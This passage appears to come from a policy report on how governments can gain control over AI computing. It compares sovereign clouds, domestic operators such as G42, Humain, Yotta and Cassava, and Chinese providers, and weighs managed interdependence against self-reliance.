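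Timing matters more than the theory of the obsolescing bargain suggests. A host is best placed to ask for reserved capacity before it grants the land and power, or when the company wants to expand. It can then protect itself by releasing power in stages. For a 100-megawatt site, it might grant 30 megawatts at first and the other 70 only after an audit confirms that local researchers have received their share. The company would accept this only if it wanted the site badly enough and trusted the state to release the rest.

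Small countries need partners to get that kind of influence. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda together have roughly 175 million people. If each requires its data to stay within its borders, a provider may decide that none of the three markets justifies a large site. If they accepted storage in any of the three and agreed on which country would host it, one data centre could serve them all, and they could negotiate jointly over prices and reserved capacity.

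## Do sovereign clouds and domestic operators put host states in control?

A government that can't negotiate much control over an ordinary cloud region can instead buy a sovereign cloud, back a domestic company or turn to a Chinese provider. A sovereign cloud is a service that a provider sells or builds to give a government or its firms more control over data, operations or access. The table applies the five questions of control to four arrangements.

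| Question | Hyperscaler's sovereign cloud | Hyperscaler's technology, run by a local partner | Domestic company with imported chips | Chinese provider with Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose territory is it? | Host state's | Host state's | Host state's | Host state's |
| Who owns the chips? | Hyperscaler | Usually the partner | Domestic company | Chinese provider, or the host state if it buys the equipment |
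| Who operates them? | Hyperscaler, sometimes with local staff only | Local partner | Domestic company, unless it brings in a foreign operator | Chinese provider |
| Who decides which customers get them? | Hyperscaler | Local partner | Domestic company and its largest customers | Chinese provider |
| Who can stop the supply? | US government | US government; the hyperscaler can also withhold updates | US government | Chinese government; Huawei's output is also limited |

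The US government can cut off new chips in three of the four arrangements, and in the fourth the host depends on China instead.

Some projects combine these arrangements. Under Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42, the Emirati company owns the physical infrastructure and Microsoft operates it, according to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies. The UAE gets the asset, but Microsoft makes many of the decisions on security and compliance.

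### Keys, administrators and updates

Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) survey sovereign products in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Some are clouds that a hyperscaler runs with extra controls. In others, a local partner runs the hyperscaler's technology. Others have no connection to the hyperscaler's network.

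The extra controls in sovereign clouds mostly concern encryption keys. Suppose a health ministry stores patient records in a hyperscaler's local region. The storage software encrypts each file with a separate key, then encrypts that key with a master key. In an ordinary region, the master key is usually in the hyperscaler's key service. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets the ministry keep it on hardware outside Microsoft's cloud. The software then needs that hardware to unlock the files, so if the ministry revokes access, Microsoft has only data it can't read.

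For AI, the ministry also needs confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory during processing and shuts out the operator's administrators. The ministry's hardware checks a signed report from the chip, which identifies the software running there, before releasing a key. Nvidia has offered this on its main data centre GPUs since the H100, so the T4s that AWS rents in Cape Town are too old for it. The ministry also has to trust the chipmaker, because the signed report is only as reliable as the chip that produces it.

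Holding the keys lets the ministry block access to its data, but it doesn't keep the service running. If the ministry lost its account because of US sanctions, as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor did, the keys wouldn't restore it.

Administrator access is the main difference between a hyperscaler's own sovereign cloud and one that a partner runs. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud is physically and logically separate from the rest of AWS, and only staff who live in the EU operate it. But AWS owns it through German subsidiaries, and the parent company is under US jurisdiction. In France, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology, and Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. S3NS and Bleu designed their services to meet SecNumCloud, France's strictest security standard, which limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39%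 together.

If American prosecutors demanded files from S3NS's cloud, Google could argue that its staff can't log in, so it doesn't have the "possession, custody, or control" that the CLOUD Act requires. AWS would have a much weaker argument about its own subsidiary. A court might still ask whether Google could get access another way, such as by changing the software.

A partner's cloud can also keep running if the hyperscaler cuts the connection. AWS says its European cloud can too, and that local staff have a copy of the source code. Other hyperscaler-run regions with extra controls generally still depend on the company's worldwide systems. Fully disconnected clouds, such as the Google systems that the Malaysian company DNeX operates for Malaysian customers, are the most separate from the hyperscaler. But Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated such clouds are.

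In all of these designs, the hyperscaler writes the updates. A local partner can test an update before installing it and refuse one it distrusts, but it can't easily write its own. If the US government banned updates, the partner's cloud would keep working at first, but it would become less safe with each new flaw and would struggle to support new generations of chips. Attackers can move quickly when a flaw becomes public. They began exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, within days of its disclosure in December 2021.

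Most of these products are for European customers, who have money and strict regulators. Sovereign versions cost more to run than ordinary regions, and a small market in Africa or Latin America may not attract one. The Gulf is an exception. In the UAE, the telecoms company du offers government customers a cloud it runs on Oracle's technology.

### What the Stanford survey found

Meinhardt and colleagues examined the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell as sovereign. They conclude that these products give countries more control over infrastructure, data and the local use of models, but "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies.

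One example is Nvidia's "AI factories", complete data centre systems that Nvidia often sells to national telecoms companies. The survey found them in 25 countries by June 2026. A telecoms company that runs its own system doesn't need a hyperscaler, but its engineers write software for Nvidia's chips, and switching to a competitor such as AMD can mean rewriting much of that software.

OpenAI offers governments local versions of its models, and sometimes data centres to run them in. The survey counted 18 of these partnerships, about half of which include data centres from OpenAI's Stargate programme. Governments can adapt the models to local languages but can't inspect or change the underlying system. They also depend on OpenAI's plans, and the company had shelved its British Stargate project by the time the survey appeared.

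The survey also found benefits. Many of the products keep public records in the country, and some give local developers their first access to GPUs.

The researchers relied on public documents, counted only products marketed as sovereign, and did not test whether any system keeps running when disconnected. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the survey's four authors is a consultant to Google. These ties make the survey's criticism of the companies more credible, since it goes against the donors' interests, but they are a reason for some caution about its advice that governments should accept certain dependencies on American providers.

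### The providers' reply

The hyperscalers say the legal risk is small in practice and they will resist improper demands. AWS says it has not disclosed to the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began publishing that figure in 2020. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Microsoft also keeps backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop serving them.

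OpenAI argues that most countries can't realistically build their own leading models and are better off with access that suits their needs. Hyperscalers can also point out that their domestic competitors use the same American chips.

These are reasonable replies, and Microsoft did fight the American warrant for its Irish emails. But a promise to sue protects customers only until the company loses, and a court may not suspend the order in the meantime. In June 2025 a senior Microsoft lawyer in France told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. The promises about service suspensions cover only Europe, so they don't protect a ministry in Nairobi or Brasília.

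### Four domestic operators

A domestic company avoids some of these problems because its headquarters, managers and machines are in the host country. The table compares four companies that rely on American chips.

| Company | Main owners | Chips or capacity in place | Planned | Main known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | Investors close to the Abu Dhabi state; Microsoft has a minority stake | 200 MW built at the main campus and being commissioned; no chip count | 1 GW for Stargate UAE, on a 5 GW campus | OpenAI at Stargate UAE |
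| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Saudi state investment fund 51%, Aramco 49% | AMD chips in use, number unpublished | 3 GW by 2030 | Saudi and foreign customers, including an unnamed American one |
| Yotta (India) | Hiranandani, an Indian property group | More than 16,000 H100s | Roughly double that, originally by the end of 2025 | India's national AI programme |
| Cassava (several African countries) | Strive Masiyiwa's group, with outside investors | 3,000 GPUs in South Africa | 12,000 GPUs in five countries | Governments and large companies |

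None of the four has announced a fixed share of its total capacity for users in the host country.

### G42 and Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is the largest of these projects. Khazna, G42's data centre company, has finished the two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts and is now testing their power, cooling and other equipment before they open, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI site in Ajman, a smaller emirate (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*).

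200 megawatts would power roughly 65,000 to 100,000 GPUs at 2 to 3 kilowatts each. The US licences G42 received in November 2025 covered up to 35,000 GB300s. To use all 200 megawatts, G42 would need more licences, or its American partners would have to import chips under their own licences.

Those partners also have much of the control. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says G42 will lead a consortium with American companies. When the partners announced Stargate UAE that month, they said G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. So American companies run the machines, although an Emirati company provides the site and much of the money.

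The preliminary agreement of May 2025 reportedly set aside a fifth of the UAE's imported chips for G42. This is the closest thing to a reserved share, but G42 is a company and can sell the capacity abroad. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export business.

The UAE may also gain influence over its tenant, OpenAI, by buying shares in the company, though minority investors rarely decide how a company uses its chips. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies. Funds in the region are reportedly in talks to join a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI.

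G42, an Emirati company, also builds abroad. By March 2026 it had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). US officials can enter the buildings in the United States with a warrant.

### Humain

Humain's funding is small relative to what it plans to build. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash in 2026 for its 49% stake. At about $44 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for around 60 megawatts, while Humain's 3-gigawatt target for 2030 would cost about $132 billion.

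Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports new loans to Humain from a Saudi state fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) says up to $293 million is for GPUs that would use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much. At Epoch AI's rates, computer hardware for 25 megawatts would cost about $750 million, so the GPU loan would cover about two fifths of it. Humain also wants to sell shares to the public, but Hancock (2026) warns in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that it may have trouble finding customers.

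AMD's MI355X chips are already running in Saudi Arabia for Humain's customers, and a joint venture plans up to 250 megawatts more from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Those customers are both in the kingdom and abroad, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*. Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia gives Humain a second supplier, but the US government licenses chip exports from both.

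Under Humain's latest agreement with Nvidia, the Saudi state would own all of the chips through Humain, but an American company may use most of them. The agreement covers up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs, with deliveries due to start in late 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. That is 60% of the total, or about 16,000 GPUs if the chips are spread evenly. Saudi companies and ministries would have to share the other 11,000 with Humain's remaining foreign customers.

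### Yotta and Cassava

India's Yotta comes closer to domestic control. Computer Weekly's *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley* reports that Yotta supplies over half of the compute for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to support Indian models. If Yotta could link all 16,000 H100s in one cluster, it could perform the 10²⁵ calculations that EU law uses to define a high-impact model in about 18 days. Leading American companies train much larger models, but the cluster would provide far more compute than a host state gets from a region with a few rented machines.

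The IndiaAI Mission gives researchers and start-ups access to GPUs from Yotta and other companies for a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (roughly 70 cents) an hour. AWS charges about $8.26 an hour on demand for each H100 in Mumbai. The government therefore influences who uses the chips by paying part of the bill, without having to own them.

In February 2026 the government's translation service, Bhashini, moved from foreign hyperscalers to Yotta. It works in 11 Indian languages and reportedly runs about 40% better than before, though some of the improvement may come from newer hardware. *Computer Weekly*'s article is an opinion piece by the founder of an AI infrastructure company in Abu Dhabi, who has an interest in promoting such investment.

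Yotta depends less on American permission than the Gulf companies do, since India isn't on the US licensing list. Even if the US added India, the 16,000 chips already there would keep working.

Cassava is harder to call domestic. It plans to install GPUs in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa, and to connect its data centres with its own fibre network so that African customers needn't send their work through Europe or the United States. Cassava has a much greater stake in Africa than Microsoft does, but it is still a foreign company to the Kenyan government. Its investors include Google and the US government's Development Finance Corporation, and GPU shipments to Egypt need a US licence.

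Cassava has said it may spend up to $720 million on the programme, or $60,000 per GPU, including everything around the chips. The 12,000 GPUs would be a large increase for Africa, but five governments can't each expect much say over a few thousand chips unless they sign contracts for them.

### The Chinese alternative

Among the Chinese providers, Huawei has cloud regions in South Africa, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Mexico, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Argentina, as well as in Southeast Asia. Alibaba has regions in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Mexico, and Tencent has them in Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

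China also finances data centres that host states own. Senegal opened one near Dakar in 2021 with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, and its president ordered ministries to move their data there from servers abroad. Tanner and colleagues report that around 40 countries have signed agreements under China's Digital Silk Road, a programme that supports telecoms networks and data centres.

These projects bring ordinary servers more often than advanced AI chips. Chinese companies need US licences for advanced American chips wherever they build, and Huawei's own Ascend chips have been scarce. In June 2025 the US official in charge of export controls estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, most of them for customers in China. Even if each had three quarters of an H100's computing power, together they would equal 150,000 H100s, less than 1% of the world's AI compute.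 Bloomberg reported the next month that Huawei was offering buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only a few thousand older-model chips, along with remote access to newer ones in China.

Chinese chips aren't entirely free of American rules either. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that anyone using Ascend chips could be breaking US export controls, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement within about a day, and Huawei said it hadn't sold any Ascend chips in the country.

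There is little evidence that host states have won better American terms by threatening to buy Chinese technology. Malaysia's announcement did not win it an exemption from US licensing. The UAE is the best example of a country that benefited from its Chinese connections, but it benefited by giving them up. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024, and both companies later received chip licences. Emirati money probably mattered at least as much, and a country can give up those connections only once. Competition may lower prices for ordinary cloud services, but governments seldom publish the contracts that would show this.

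### The case for managed interdependence

Tanner and colleagues divide what AI depends on into layers, such as minerals, energy, chips, data centres, data, models and applications, and argue that almost no country can control them all. The United States relies on Taiwan to make its most advanced chips and on China to process many minerals. A country that tries to do everything itself may spend heavily on facilities that few customers want.

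They recommend "managed interdependence", which means choosing where to rely on others and limiting the damage if a supplier fails. For each layer, a government should ask:

- whether a disruption there would hold up everything else,
- whether policy could improve its position within three to five years,
- whether alternative suppliers exist, and
- how it can reduce the risk if it has to depend on foreigners.

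For a country like Kenya, chips are essential, but no policy will produce a domestic supply within five years and there are few alternative suppliers. The sensible response is to secure long contracts and keep some spare capacity. Cloud services are also essential, but the government has more choice over them. It can keep copies of its data with a second provider and require software that runs on several clouds. It can also support domestic companies in applications and local-language data straight away.

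The weakness of this strategy is that a country's suppliers can all be subject to the same foreign government. If Kenya keeps its data with both AWS and Microsoft, a technical failure at one does little harm, but US sanctions could cut off both on the same day. "Interdependence" also suggests that each side needs the other. The United States does need the Netherlands for ASML and Taiwan for TSMC, but it would lose little without Kenya's data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC are donors to Brookings, and the strategy allows extensive use of their products.

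### The case for fuller self-reliance

A stronger argument for self-reliance treats it as insurance. Suppose a state runs its tax, payment and identity systems in a hyperscaler's region, and a domestic service would cost $40 million a year more. If losing those systems would cost the country $2 billion, the domestic service is worth the money once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 2%:

$40 million / $2 billion = 2%

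Moving all of the country's computing to a domestic service might cost an extra $1 billion a year and prevent a $5 billion loss in a cut-off. The move would then be worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeded 20%. These figures are invented and assume that the domestic service is just as reliable, but they show why there is a much stronger case for moving a small set of essential systems than for moving everything.

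Supporters also expect domestic companies to learn by doing. A country that only rents from hyperscalers may never train the engineers it would need to replace those companies' services. China is the best evidence that a determined state can gain substantial control. Tanner and colleagues say it comes closer than any other country to controlling every layer. But China has a huge home market and has spent tens of billions of dollars on its chip industry, and its AI chips still lag behind Nvidia's.

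Most host states cannot afford the costs. Supporters of EuroStack, a proposal for European digital infrastructure, want about €300 billion over ten years, which would pay for shared capacity but not every layer. That is about $35 billion a year, or around 5% of what the four largest American companies expected to spend in 2026 and roughly a quarter of Kenya's annual economic output.

Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI can also become a tool of digital authoritarianism. A domestic operator may find it harder than a foreign one to refuse the host government's demand for a journalist's files, so giving the state more control can leave its citizens less protected.

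Many governments could manage a smaller programme. A domestic company could own and operate a few thousand GPUs, and the state could run its essential services on them using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best proprietary ones by about 15 months on average, a delay that matters little for translating forms or sorting tax returns. No foreign company could switch these services off remotely, but the state would still have to import new chips every five or six years.
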